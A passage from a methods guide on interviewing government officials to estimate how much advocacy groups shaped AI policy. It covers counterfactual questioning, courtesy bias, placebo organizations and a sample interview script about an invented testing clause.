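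They also offer hindsight bias as an explanation of McKenzie's results, but it doesn't fit the winners he studied. Hindsight bias should have made successful owners too confident that they would have succeeded without the prize, so they should have underestimated its effect, but they overestimated it. The women in the franchise program underestimated the program's effect and the winners in Nigeria overestimated the prize's, so an evaluator can't correct every answer in the same direction.

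### Why some answers were better than others

People's accuracy probably depends partly on whether they could see the alternative. The women in Nairobi lived in the same neighborhoods as women who had not got into the programs, and could see how many of them had opened a salon. An entrant who lost in Nigeria may never have seen what a firm like hers does with $50,000. The job trainees' most obvious comparison was their own past, which is a poor guide to what they would have earned later without training, because people tend to seek training when they are out of work and many would have found a job anyway.

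Accuracy also depends on the outcome people are asked about. The losers in McKenzie's study were good at judging whether they would have a firm but bad at judging how large it would be. People can still get yes-or-no outcomes wrong, as the winners did about the survival of their firms.

The best evidence is on the form of the question, because two of the studies tried different questions about the same thing. Graham and Coppock varied the wording at random, and the Nairobi team asked the same women about themselves and about others. The other comparisons are between studies that also differ in country, population and subject, so explanations of them are partly guesses. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox recommend naming the outcome and the period, asking for a number instead of a yes or no, and making it clear that the case is imagined. Precise questions make errors easier to see but don't prevent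 them. McKenzie's questions largely followed these recommendations, and people still got the size of their firms wrong.

### What carries over to officials

None of these experiments questioned officials or legislators. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox wrote in 2021 that, after looking for more than a decade, they had found little evidence on whether novices or experts can judge a program's effect afterwards in surveys. They didn't study officials in particular, so a test of officials may exist. For now, though, an evaluator who relies on an official's account of what would otherwise have happened is extrapolating from trainees, shopkeepers and voters.

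The lessons about wording should apply best to officials, who are as likely as anyone to hear "did it help?" as a request for their opinion of the helper. The lesson about outcomes probably applies too. If the official in the opening example is sure that the rules would have included outside testing anyway, her answer is like the one the losers in McKenzie's study got right. Her view that testers would have had five days instead of fifteen is more like an estimate of the number of employees, and the evaluator should trust it less unless the drafts support it.

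People in these experiments were asked about their own lives, while an official is asked about a decision that dozens of people made. This may make her more accurate, because she can describe how her colleagues behave without flattering herself. But she was also part of the group. If she is proud of the clause, she may be as sure that her unit would have written it anyway as the franchise women in Nairobi were that they would have opened a salon. If the comparison holds, organizations that teach officials something will lose more credit than organizations that give them something ready to use. An official who learned from a think tank how to test AI models may come to feel that she always knew how, but she can still remember who sent her a number to copy into a draft.

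She also saw more of the alternatives than most respondents did. She may have read the earlier draft, the rival amendments and the other letters, and she knows which of them her superiors took seriously. She is therefore closer to the women in Nairobi than to the losers in Nigeria when judging whether someone else had already made the same point. This knowledge helps her much less in judging what would have turned up later. The official in Tokyo knows about the consultant in her budget, but not about a report that another institute would have written if the think tank had not written one first.

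An official interviewed now about the French text of May 2022 has to remember what she thought more than four years ago. The women in Nairobi answered within about two years of the program's start, and Graham and Coppock's respondents answered within minutes. Graham and Coppock cite long-running studies in which people remembered their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. An official who now supports duties for developers may honestly believe that she supported them before anyone wrote to her.

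The experiments provide little evidence about how accurate people are when they have a stake in the answer. An official may want to please the organization's evaluator, to present the law as her own unit's work or, as Mazzini may, to support a current view of the law. Evaluators can measure some of the effect of politeness by including in the survey a placebo organization, one known to have played no part. There is no comparable check for the other motives.

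The most serious obstacle is the small number of officials and comparable cases. The good results from Nairobi are averages, and an average can be accurate even if most of the individual answers are poor, as long as the errors fall in both directions. An evaluator of one clause may find only four officials who remember it. With so few answers, the errors have little chance to cancel, and they won't cancel at all if the four have told one another the same story for years. The Nairobi method also needs a group of similar cases. An evaluator can ask an official to think of ten clauses on which no outside group wrote to her unit, and to say in how many of them the number changed between the first draft and the last, but the official may not have worked on ten comparable clauses.

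*Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) suggests another way to use unreliable answers. People are wrong in systematic ways about what they would buy, so the researchers learned how people's answers relate to their real choices and used that relationship to correct the answers. This worked for snacks at 25 and 75 cents and for loans on a crowdfunding site. The correction requires many decisions for which researchers know both the answer and the real choice, and there are few of these in legislation.

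In the laboratory, they also tried several common remedies, such as asking people to take the question seriously or to say what others would choose. Most of these brought new biases without reducing the old one, so interviewers should be cautious about using them. Asking about others worked in Nairobi but failed in the laboratory, perhaps because the women in Nairobi were reporting what they had seen around them. An official asked what "a ministry like yours" would have done should therefore be able to name ministries she has seen do it.

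An evaluator could test officials directly on small outcomes. An organization that plans to brief parliamentary assistants on an amendment could offer the briefing to a random half of the interested offices and count how many offices in each half support the amendment. A year later, an evaluator could ask the briefed assistants what their office would have done without the briefing, and compare their answers with what the other half did. Assistants talk to one another, so some of the content would reach the other half and make the measured effect too small. The test also would not cover rare decisions such as founding an AI safety institute. But it would show whether assistants' errors resemble those of the women in Nairobi or the winners in Nigeria, and an evaluator could then decide in which direction to adjust their answers.

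## Choosing the officials and writing the questions

An official's accuracy depends partly on what she could see at the time, so the evaluator should choose officials by their role in the decision. A random sample of a ministry would consist mostly of people who never read the draft policy. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues for non-random samples in research that reconstructs decisions. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024), in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, would start with people who took part directly, then add those close enough to have heard about it first-hand. They give less weight to people far removed in time from the events, and they care little about the total number of interviews. They mention two articles in the same journal, one with more than 600 interviews and the other with 35, and deny that the larger number makes the evidence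 stronger.

### Whom to interview

For the invented clause that gives outside testers fifteen working days, the evaluator should try to find people in five roles. The drafter knows which text she copied and which number she typed first, but she may not know why her superiors accepted it. The head of her unit saw options that never reached a draft and knows what the minister would have refused. But he may have first seen the number fifteen in the finished text and not know that anyone outside had proposed a longer period. A political adviser knows about the bargaining, for example whether fifteen days was agreed in exchange for another government's support.

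An opponent inside government, perhaps someone in an industry department who wanted to keep five days, has no reason to flatter the think tank. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo cite an example from Tasha Fairfield's research on a 2005 Chilean tax reform. A right-wing deputy told her the opposition could have blocked the reform but reluctantly let it through, because voters cared about fairness and a fight would have hurt its presidential candidates. He had little reason to say so unless it was true. But opponents don't always speak against their own interest, since someone who dislikes a clause may enjoy saying that lobbyists wrote it. The industry official is more convincing if she says the minister already wanted a longer period before any lobbyist wrote to him.

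A former official can usually speak more freely, but the evaluator should find out where she works now. *Refining advocacy assessment* (Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley, 2017) found that a small core of people often spend much of their careers on one issue and move between government, campaign groups and funders. Such a person can describe the clause from several sides, but she may also have worked for the organization that claims credit for it. Her colleagues may recognize her from an anonymous quotation because the circle is so small.

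An official's job title can be a poor guide to what they know about a decision. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo give the example of Anatoly Dobrynin, who was the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis but learned about the missiles only after the Americans had found them. Similarly, the official who presents the testing clause at conferences may have joined the unit after June, so the evaluator should ask the first few interviewees for the names of the people who drafted it.

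In Brussels these roles are spread over the Commission, the Council and the Parliament, so Dür's warning about easily available Commission officials matters more there. A Commission official may prefer an account in which the original proposal was sound and the negotiators spoiled it. An AI Office official who worked on the Code of Practice may want to stress how much outside comments changed the text, because of complaints that the Office favored American companies. An evaluator who hears only from the Commission can't correct for either motive.

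Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend holding interviews in the order of the events. Oliver Kaplan, who studied how Colombian villages protected themselves from armed groups, interviewed villagers before former fighters, so that he knew which protective measures to ask the fighters about and could spot omissions in their accounts. For the testing clause, the evaluator would first ask the think tank what it sent, to whom and on what date, and then interview the drafter, the unit head and the adviser, in that order. If nobody in the unit received the paper and no one else passed on its argument, she can skip the interview with the adviser.

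Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo would stop interviewing people in the same role once they repeat what others have said. That is sensible when the interviewees worked separately, but four members of one unit may agree because they have been discussing the clause with each other for a year. After two matching accounts from the same office, interviewing someone in a rival department is probably more useful than interviewing a third person from that office.

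### Access and refusals

Video calls and automatic transcripts have made interviews with officials easier to arrange, but Cairney, Williams and Head (2026) argue in *Interviewing policymaker elites* that they have become politically harder. Civil servants have to keep their advice to ministers confidential, and many have learned to say as little as possible in case of an inquiry. Officials may also gain nothing from an interview that is valuable to the researcher. Researchers therefore often rely on personal contacts to get interviews, but seldom mention this when they publish.

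Evaluators who lack such contacts can still write a short, personal request that shows they know the official's work. They should also name the person they want, because a press office may otherwise offer someone more junior who is free. Giger and Pereira (2025), in *Invitation letters increase response rates in elite surveys*, ran a randomized trial in which German and British local politicians were more likely to complete a survey after an invitation by post than after one by email alone. That result may not carry over to interviews with civil servants in Seoul, but a letter costs little. Evaluators should also try Paris, despite French politicians' and officials' reputation for being reluctant to talk to researchers. Leuffen (2006), in *Bienvenue or Access Denied?*, had a better experience there than that reputation suggests, though he admits that he never tested his techniques for getting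 in.

The organization under evaluation often has the best contacts, and it will probably offer to make introductions. Officials recruited that way know whose work the interview is about before the first question, and the sample consists of people who like the organization. It's better to ask the organization for a list of everyone it approached, including those who never replied, and to write to them independently. Cairney and colleagues call the wider danger a streetlight effect, in which researchers talk to whoever is easiest to reach or feels least at risk.

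Some people will still refuse, and the evaluator can work out how much that might matter. Suppose six officials worked on the number of testing days and four agree to talk. Three of the four, or 75%, say the number would have stayed at five without the think tank's paper. Among all six, the share could be anywhere from three out of six (50%), if both missing officials would have disagreed, to five out of six (83%), if both would have agreed.

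The two officials who refused may well differ from the four who talked. An official who copied a think tank's wording without telling her superiors has a reason to avoid the subject, and her refusal makes the paper look less influential than it was. Another may refuse because he never read the paper and sees no point in discussing it, which makes the paper look more influential than it was. The evaluator seldom knows why an official refused, but she can ask one factual question by email, such as whether the official was working on the clause in April. An official's role matters more than the percentage who refused. If an official who refused was the only one who handled the second draft, agreement among the four who talked is weak evidence about that draft.

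An official may agree to talk only without a recording. Cairney and colleagues advise taking brief notes in that case and writing up the details immediately afterwards. Notes can lose the exact wording, which matters in a counterfactual interview because "it would have stayed at five" and "it might have stayed at five" mean different things. The evaluator can reduce this problem by reading the main answer back to the official before leaving. Cairney and colleagues also suggest letting interviewees see the text before publication. Some will then withdraw a statement, and the evaluator should count that as a partial refusal.

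### Asking soon or asking late

BetterEvaluation's *Evaluating policy influence and advocacy* includes a checklist by Annette Boaz and others. One item is whether an evaluation allows enough time for change to occur while respondents can still remember it. This is harder with officials, who can often say least while events are fresh in their memory. Cairney and colleagues note that senior policymakers' public reflections often appear long after the event, once they have left office.

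In the spring of 2006, evaluators from the American group Innovation Network were following a coalition that wanted immigration reform. A bill was moving through the Senate and hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating, so the evaluators felt unable to take up the leaders' time with interviews and lacked information about the coalition's dealings with policymakers. *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, by Coffman and Reed, describes how the evaluators then began to hold debriefs shortly after each intense period. Advocates can talk freely that soon afterward, but an official may still be negotiating the text.

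One solution is to talk to the official twice. Soon after the text becomes public, a ten-minute call can establish the dates of the drafts, who wrote them and who sent comments. The counterfactual questions can wait until the subject is less sensitive. If only one interview is possible, an early one is probably better for questions about a number or phrase in the text, because people forget those details quickly. A later one may be better for asking whether a ministry would have founded an institute at all. Officials are likely to remember the answer, but can't easily discuss it while the institute's budget is in dispute.

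Timing limits the evaluator's choice of officials in October 2026. The AI Office received its enforcement powers only in August, so its staff may take a question about the Code to be about a future case. South Korea is still in the grace period before the first fines. Tokyo's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, so its origins are easier to discuss, but the people who planned it have to remember the details of meetings from nearly three years ago.

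### Starting without a name

An official who hears the organization's name at the start of an interview may build her whole story around it. The bellwether method avoids this by not telling respondents beforehand exactly what the interview is about. Evaluators use it to find out whether an issue has reached the political agenda, and at least half of the respondents must have no special connection to the issue. The Harvard Family Research Project developed the method to evaluate a campaign for universal preschool in California. Coffman and Reed report that in 2005 evaluators interviewed 40 influential people from politics, business, the media and other fields, and in 2008 they interviewed more than 70.

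The Californian respondents knew only that they would discuss education policy for children. According to Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda*, the interviewer began even more broadly, asking about policy in general and "what three issues or priorities" were at the top of the state's agenda. Anyone who mentioned preschool at that point did so unprompted. Later questions narrowed to preschool.

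The method measures how prominent an issue is, not how much one group contributed to its prominence. People with no connection to the testing clause can't say why a number changed, so the requirement to include them doesn't apply here. The evaluator can still keep the open beginning by telling the official which decision the interview is about without mentioning the organization, which is a form of blindfolding.

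Gonzalez-Ocantos used a similar order in his research on why Latin American judges began to convict soldiers for human rights crimes. He suspected that campaign groups had taught the judges international law. He planned to ask one judge how the judge had seen such cases in the 1990s, then whether a lack of legal knowledge had been an obstacle, then how he had become convinced that good legal arguments existed, and only then about the groups. The judge brought up the groups in answering the first question. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo give such an unprompted account more weight than one that follows a hint.

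That seems right, with two reservations. The official may mention a think tank because she met its director last week, or leave one out because a colleague pasted its wording into the draft without saying where it came from. Silence in the first ten minutes therefore doesn't prove that the organization did nothing, and the evaluator has to name it eventually.

### Six questions, badly and better put

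One real case is the claim about the Future of Life Institute, which should be put to someone who worked on general-purpose AI for the French presidency in the first half of 2022.

| Step | Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the decision | How important was the Future of Life Institute to the French text? | How did the presidency come to propose duties for developers of general-purpose AI? |
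| Drafts and options | Do you remember how the text developed? | In November 2021 the Council's text exempted general-purpose AI. What did the next version you saw say, and when did you see it? |
| Who brought each option | Did the idea come from civil society? | Where did you first come across the idea that developers should have a risk management system? How did it reach you? |
| The counterfactual | Would the AI Act have covered ChatGPT without the Institute? | Suppose that nothing from the Institute had reached your team before May 2022, and that everyone else had done what they did. Would the text have included duties for developers? If not then, when? Which duties? |
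| Who else would have supplied it | Was the Institute's contribution unique? | If the Institute had stayed silent, who might have made the same argument instead, and by when? |
| What would show it | Can you prove that? | Which draft, email or note would show whether I have understood this correctly? |

Answers to the weak version of the first question would partly reflect what the official thinks of the Institute, which is the same problem that affects answers to the pollsters' question about Tony Cornish. The weak second question encourages the official to summarize. A dated text gives her something definite to correct, and Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo suggest opening with a significant early event to help people recall events from years ago. Dür lists imposing a story on unconnected events among the common failings of memory, so the evaluator should be more interested in the dates than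 in how coherent the account is.

In the third question, "civil society" is too broad, and "how did it reach you?" draws out accounts of conversations that weren't written down. Olga Löblová, whose research Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo discuss, interviewed experts and decision-makers about how experts influence policy, and learned of dinner parties and informal meetings that were missing from her other sources. The evaluator should also raise the rival explanations by name, because an official who credits one source hasn't ruled out the others. For the French text, these include the March 2022 hearing in the Parliament and whatever other governments asked for.

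The weak counterfactual question confuses the May 2022 text with the 2024 law, so an official could answer yes because of ChatGPT alone. The better question asks about a text she worked on. It comes after questions about what actually happened, to keep the real and imagined cases separate, as Graham and Coppock's two-step question does. It also assumes everyone else would have behaved the same, while the fifth question lets others react. An official who confuses these two questions may say "someone would have told us" without noticing that nobody else had.

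The last question lets the official correct the evaluator without having to defend herself. Beyers, Braun and colleagues argue in *Let's talk! On the practice and method of interviewing policy experts* that checking interviews against other data improves the interviews and also tests the data. For instance, if the official remembers a meeting that is missing from the ministry's published list, the evaluator learns that either her memory or the list is wrong. She may be unable to hand over an internal email, but she can often say whether one exists and roughly when it was sent.

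### A probability instead of yes or no

Officials tend to answer counterfactual questions with "probably". One may mean 55% and another 95%, and an evaluator who records both as "yes" loses that difference. McKenzie asked Nigerian entrepreneurs for a chance out of 100, and evaluators can ask officials for the same kind of estimate of whether a clause would exist without the organization, and of whether its timing and content would be the same.

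Suppose that an official in Tokyo thinks the AI Safety Institute had a 40% chance of opening by February 2024 without a certain organization's seminar. She puts the chance at 70% a year later and at 90% after two years. The chance that Japan would still have had no institute then falls from 60% to 30% and finally to 10%. If it fell steadily between those dates, the seminar's expected contribution over the two years is:

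(60% + 30%) / 2 × 12 months + (30% + 10%) / 2 × 12 months = 5.4 + 2.4 = 7.8 months

For content, the evaluator can ask the official to divide 100 points among the possible outcomes. For the invented clause, the official might give 50 points to five days, 30 to ten days and 20 to fifteen. The expected number without the paper is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 8.5 days, so the paper added 6.5 days on average. If the evaluator had simply asked what the number would have been, the official would probably have said five, and the paper would have appeared to add ten days.

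These figures are only as good as the official's judgment, and 7.8 months looks much more exact than it is. The Nigerian entrepreneurs gave percentages too, and they were often wrong. The main benefit of asking for a number is that the evaluator can follow up on it. If the official says 80, the evaluator can ask what the other 20 consists of, and the official may then remember the trade association's letter. Some officials will dislike giving numbers about their own minister but may be willing to say whether the chance was closer to 60 or to 90. If not, the evaluator should write down their exact words and not press further.

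The bellwether interview also includes a question about likelihood, but it asks about the next five years. An evaluator who starts work before a decision can use it to ask how likely a clause is to survive. Officials would then answer without knowing the result, but few evaluations start early enough for this.

### A script for the testing clause

The script assumes that the first draft, dated 3 March, specified five days and that the final text, dated 12 June, specified fifteen. A trade association wrote to the unit on 24 March. On 7 April, the invented think tank, here called the Larkfield Institute, published its paper asking for thirty days.

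Before the first question, the interviewer says, "I'm studying how the clause on outside testing came to be written. I won't name you or your unit. A funder is paying for the study, and I'll tell you at the end what it wants to know. May I record this, or would you prefer me to take notes?"

1. "The clause gives testers fifteen working days with a new model. How did it end up like that?" (Wait, then ask "What else?" until she has nothing to add.)
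2. "Here are the texts of 3 March and 12 June. What happened to the number in between? Are there versions that I don't have?"
3. "Which other numbers did your unit consider, and where did each come from?" (If she hasn't mentioned them: "Did you see a trade association's letter of 24 March? A paper by the Larkfield Institute of 7 April? What did you do with them?")
4. "Imagine that the Larkfield paper had never reached anyone in government, and that everybody else had done exactly what they did. What is the chance, out of 100, that the June text would have required outside testing at all? If it hadn't, when would a later text have done so? And if it had, how many days would testers have got?" (After each answer: "What makes you think so?")
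5. "Now suppose that other people could have reacted to Larkfield's silence. Who might have asked for more days, and by when? Had any of them started work on it?"
6. "Is there a draft or a message that would show whether I've got this right? I don't need a copy, only the date and who wrote it."

Before leaving, the evaluator reads back her notes on the number of days and asks, "Who worked on this clause and would disagree with you?" She then explains that the study is about Larkfield's paper and asks whether the official wants to change anything. She writes any change next to the original answer, because a sudden rise in the credit given to Larkfield may be politeness.

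The script takes about 45 minutes with a talkative official. Cairney and colleagues recommend trying the questions on another researcher first, partly to practice moving between them when the official answers out of order. They also pass on advice from older guides, including those published in 2002 by Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman and by Jeffrey Berry. The interviewer should restate the purpose at the start, explain who she is, and know the public facts well enough that the official doesn't have to teach them. Berry wants the interview to feel like a good talk among old friends. That will help with questions 1 to 3, but it may do some harm at question 4 if the official thinks the interviewer hopes for a particular answer.

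If the official has only fifteen minutes, the evaluator should keep questions 1 and 2 and the part of question 4 about the number of days. She can ask for the documents by email.

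## Credit given out of courtesy, and how to measure it

Interviewers following the script for the testing clause don't reveal that the study is about the Larkfield Institute until the interview is almost over. An official who knew from the start might give Larkfield more credit than she thinks it deserves, to be polite. Emily Jones named this "courtesy bias" in a 1963 article on surveys in South-East Asia, where respondents tended to tell interviewers what they thought would please them. Wanting to please the researcher isn't confined to that region. In 1959 the psychologist Martin Orne described "demand characteristics", the cues from which people in an experiment work out what the researcher hopes to find. Undergraduate subjects would carry out almost any task, however pointless, and often shared the experimenter's hope that the study would succeed.

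Courtesy is hardest to avoid when the interviewer works for the organization, because a frank answer may mean telling a visitor that her work made no difference. An outside interviewer helps only if the official doesn't know who the client is, and the official will probably guess if the client arranged the meeting. An official who relies on a think tank for news of foreign testing methods, or who will sit beside its director at the next workshop, also has a practical reason not to call its paper useless, whoever is asking. A few officials will give too little credit instead. People in experiments sometimes resent the researcher and try to prove the hypothesis wrong, and an official who is tired of a campaign group may likewise deny it credit it earned.

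### Two identical videos in Bangalore

*"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012), a paper on human-computer interaction, measured how much people favor a product they believe is the interviewer's own. The researchers interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, of whom 200 were students at an elite scientific institute and 250 drove auto rickshaws, the city's three-wheeled taxis. In the first experiment, 200 of the men watched the same 21-second music video in the same player on two identical smartphones, but the interviewer said that one phone used "my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

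Of the 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, while 56 saw no difference. One of the two interviewers, both women, had grown up in the neighborhood, and the other was a white foreigner who needed a translator to talk to the drivers.

| Respondents | Interviewer | Preferred her phone | Preferred the other | Saw no difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
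| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |

The fivefold preference comes from only 42 drivers, and its difference from the other ratios could be due to chance. A second experiment gave firmer evidence. Dell and colleagues made one video so blurred and jerky that, when the interviewer claimed neither phone, 38 of 50 drivers chose the better video and 4 chose the worse. When the foreign interviewer claimed the phone with the worse video, 27 drivers chose that video and 19 chose the better one. When the local interviewer did so, 18 chose the worse video and 29 the better. The difference between the interviewers was only just statistically significant. The foreign interviewer always had a translator beside her when she spoke to drivers, so her status, the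 translator's presence or both may explain the difference.

The men's explanations should worry an evaluator more than their choices. One student, who had watched the same video twice, praised the interviewer's player for its better frame rate and sharper picture. Dell and colleagues think that participants like him believed what they said and found reasons to support it. An official's detailed, confident account could arise the same way, which weakens the On Think Tanks article's argument that confident testimony from insiders is evidence of impact.

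### Why officials may be less polite than rickshaw drivers

The interviewers in Bangalore always matched or outranked the men they questioned, so the experiment can't show how more senior respondents would answer. A head of unit usually outranks the evaluator and is used to refusing lobbyists. The students, who were roughly the interviewers' equals, also resisted better than the drivers when one video was plainly worse. Only 10 of 50 students chose the worse video when the foreign interviewer claimed it as hers, although just 1 of 50 chose it when she claimed neither.

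But an official can't see the law that would have passed without Larkfield's paper. In that respect she is like the students who compared identical videos and preferred the interviewer's phone by 49 to 25. She has worked on the clause for months, though, while they watched each phone for 21 seconds. A foreign evaluator who works through a translator in Tokyo or Seoul can't assume a fivefold bias either, since norms of politeness differ there.

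### An invented lobby group in three US states

An evaluator can measure part of this generosity by asking officials to rate an organization that did nothing. Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues tried this in Louisiana (*Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, 2013), then added North Carolina and Tennessee (*Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, 2015). In each state they chose a recent bill on charter schools or school vouchers and asked legislators and "political insiders", such as lobbyists and policy analysts, to rate the influence of five or six real advocacy groups from 1 to 7. The list also included a placebo organization called Road to Educational Achievement, or REACH.

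REACH averaged 2.26 among the 181 people who rated every group on their list. It would have scored 1 if respondents had recognized that it did nothing.

| State | What happened to the bill | REACH's score | Supporters of the bill, above REACH | Opponents, above REACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Passed | about 2.5 | +2.05 | +0.59 |
| North Carolina | Passed in a weaker form | about 2.5 | +2.25 | +0.53 |
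| Tennessee | Withdrawn | 1.73 | +2.45 | +2.38 |
| All three | | 2.26 | +2.25 | +1.15 |

The Louisiana scores aren't quite comparable with the others. According to the technical appendix to the Brookings Institution's *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, respondents there either ranked the seven groups from 1 to 7 or sorted 42 cards into a fixed pattern, so a high place for one group pushed others down. In North Carolina and Tennessee, respondents could give every group a 1, yet REACH scored about 0.8 points higher in North Carolina. An evaluator in Brussels therefore has to measure the local figure instead of borrowing the American 2.26.

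Each of the 42 cards in Louisiana paired a group with a tactic. The 27 people who sorted them rated personal communication with REACH's representatives 3.1 and its grassroots campaign 2.4, although neither had taken place. They also rated personal communication highest for the real groups. They were probably applying a general belief about which kinds of lobbying work, much as the job trainees may have credited the more expensive services.

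The winning side tended to get more credit. Where the bill passed, its supporters scored about two points above REACH and its opponents little more than half a point. In Tennessee, where the bill failed, the two sides were almost level. Whitehurst and colleagues take this as support for the method, because the more influential side should win. But people would give the same ratings if they inferred influence from who won. An AI safety organization whose clause survived the final negotiation may therefore outscore an equally persuasive one whose clause was dropped in the last week.

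The two reports differ on whether respondents favored their own side. In Louisiana, supporters of the bill rated the supporting groups 0.7 points higher than opponents did, and opponents rated the opposing groups 0.9 points higher than supporters did. The 2013 report describes both differences as statistically significant. The 2015 report gives the same averages but finds a significant difference only in Tennessee, where supporters of the failed bill rated their own side's groups higher than opponents did. Only ten of the Louisiana respondents were opponents, so neither report's conclusion about Louisiana is secure.

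Legislators, who had made the decisions, seldom answered. Their response rates were 20% in Louisiana, 23% in North Carolina and 17% in Tennessee, compared with 83%, 40% and 44% for insiders. Some legislators in Louisiana didn't recognize the organizations behind the survey, and some feared that opponents would use the results against them. The survey also reached them 13 months after the bill passed and just after a court had ruled the bill's funding unconstitutional, and one legislator asked the researchers whether they knew the bill had been thrown out.

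Whitehurst and colleagues suggest surveying only insiders in future, because insiders and legislators gave similar ratings to each side as a whole. That would be cheaper, but the two disagreed about some individual groups. In Louisiana, insiders rated two groups more than a point higher than legislators did. One of them, the Black Alliance for Educational Options, had directed much of its work at Black legislators, so most other legislators may never have noticed it. An AI safety organization that persuades a single drafter would have the same problem in a survey of a whole ministry.

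### What the placebo score leaves out

Rogers and Goldrick-Rab (2015), in *Review of Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, think the placebo is probably an improvement on ordinary influence surveys. But they reject the 2015 report's claim to quantify influence, because the ratings are still only perceptions. They also criticize the low response rate, the large share of insiders among respondents, and the report's failure to say how many people correctly gave REACH the lowest rating. Without that number, an average of 2.26 could mean that nearly everyone gave REACH a 2 or a 3, or that four-fifths gave it a 1 and the rest a 7. In the first case people are avoiding the bottom of the scale, and in the second some have confused REACH with a real group.

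In a comment on the Louisiana study, the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, called the placebo a "clever twist" but warned that a law may not last and that skill in getting a policy adopted doesn't make the policy sound. Utah, for example, enacted a universal voucher program in February 2007, and voters struck it down that November, before any child had received a voucher. A funder should ask whether an AI clause will last and whether it is sound, but officials' ratings of influence don't measure either.

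A further limit concerns courtesy itself. Suppose that an official privately believes an organization had influence *I*, that she gives *g* extra points to any name on a list, and that she gives *c* more to this organization because she knows the interviewer is asking on its behalf. Then:

rating of the organization = I + g + c

rating of the placebo = g

gap = I + c

REACH's score measured *g*. The respondents had little reason to connect the researchers with one particular group, so *c* was probably small. The Walton Family Foundation, which invests heavily in organizations that do education advocacy, paid for the 2015 study, but Whitehurst and colleagues state that it was involved only in the decision to fund it. If Larkfield sent its own staff to interview officials, the officials' politeness toward Larkfield would not extend to the placebo, and the gap would overstate Larkfield's influence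 by *c*. The evaluator therefore needs to include a placebo to remove *g* and hide the client's identity to remove *c*.

### Ten officials are too few to see a small gap

Suppose that ten officials rate both Larkfield and a placebo from 1 to 7, and that the evaluator subtracts one rating from the other for each official. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is a reasonable guess. The standard errors in the Brookings Institution's appendix imply that individual ratings of REACH varied by about 1.25 to 1.5 points. If ratings of Larkfield vary as much as ratings of the placebo, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the differences will vary by the same amount. The 95% confidence interval then extends on either side of the average difference by:

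2.26 × 1.5 / √10 = 1.07 points

(The 2.26 is the *t* value for ten observations and matches REACH's average by coincidence.) If Larkfield scores 0.5 points above the placebo, the interval runs from −0.57 to 1.57, so the evaluator can't tell whether officials give Larkfield more credit than an organization that did nothing. She would need about 37 officials to narrow the interval to half a point either way, and few clauses have that many people who remember them. With four officials, the interval is 2.4 points either way, almost as large as the biggest gap in the table of the three states.

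In a small study, the placebo is more useful as a factual question. When asking about the trade association's letter and the Larkfield paper, the interviewer can also ask whether the official saw anything from an organization that sent nothing. If the official says she remembers a paper from that organization, the evaluator should be more cautious about her memory of Larkfield's. She may only have confused two think tanks, but then she may also have credited Larkfield with someone else's argument.

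### Interviewers who don't know the client

Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to dissociate themselves from any particular product and to ask for facts instead of opinions. They cite research in Indonesian health centers, where patients held back criticism from the government workers who collected their views. A description of a meeting and its result leaves less room for politeness than a rating from 1 to 7. In the Tennessee study, for example, a legislator told the researchers that one group had brought a supporter to his office who didn't know the bill well, and that he still opposed the bill afterward.

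The interviewer shouldn't work for the organization or expect money from it. In AI policy this also means checking who else pays her, because one funder may support both the organization and the evaluator. The drawback of independence is that officials may not know the interviewer, just as the Louisiana legislators didn't recognize the researchers. Dell and colleagues also mention a study in Kenya in which respondents admitted lying to interviewers who were strangers, because they distrusted the strangers' motives.

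James Copestake and colleagues at the University of Bath went further with the Qualitative Impact Protocol, a method for evaluating development projects. Interviewers ask people what has changed in their lives, and neither side knows which organization or project the study is about. Analysts who do know then look for changes that respondents link to the project unprompted.

This kind of blindfolding is harder with officials. A farmer can describe her harvest to an interviewer who knows nothing about the project, but an interviewer asking about the testing clause has to know the drafts and the papers, and must eventually name one of them. A workable compromise is for one evaluator to write the script and another to conduct the interview without knowing which of the script's three or four organizations is the client. The counterfactual question then has to cover each organization. In the script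 for the testing clause, it covers only Larkfield, which reveals the client. Asking it about the trade association's letter and the placebo as well would hide the client better, but would take perhaps ten more minutes, which an official with only a quarter of an hour can't spare.

Some officials will guess who the client is anyway. Before revealing the client, the interviewer can ask, "Whose work do you think this study is about?" and write down the answer. If the officials who guessed Larkfield gave it more credit than the others did, they may have been polite, or they may have thought of Larkfield because its work had mattered to them.

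Blindfolding also hides the client's identity, which the official may care about, until the end of the script. If she insists on knowing sooner, the evaluator should tell her and mark the interview as not blindfolded. Officials who find out at the end should be free to withdraw everything they said. This matters most for a civil servant who needs permission to take part in a study for a campaign group, because the evaluator may have led her to break a rule by telling her only afterwards.

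### An invented placebo or a real one

Putting an invented organization on the list means lying to a public official. The lie is small, but she may search her inbox for the organization, mention it to a colleague, or feel foolish when she learns that she credited an organization that doesn't exist. The AI policy circle is small, so she will probably tell others, and the next evaluator will find it harder to get interviews.

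The 2013 report says that REACH, the placebo, didn't exist, but the 2015 report explains that the name was short for Road to Educational Achievement through Choice, a real group in Pennsylvania that played no part in any of the three bills. Respondents who had heard of the group may have been rating it. Whitehurst and colleagues included a second placebo in Tennessee and North Carolina to test whether the name affected the score.

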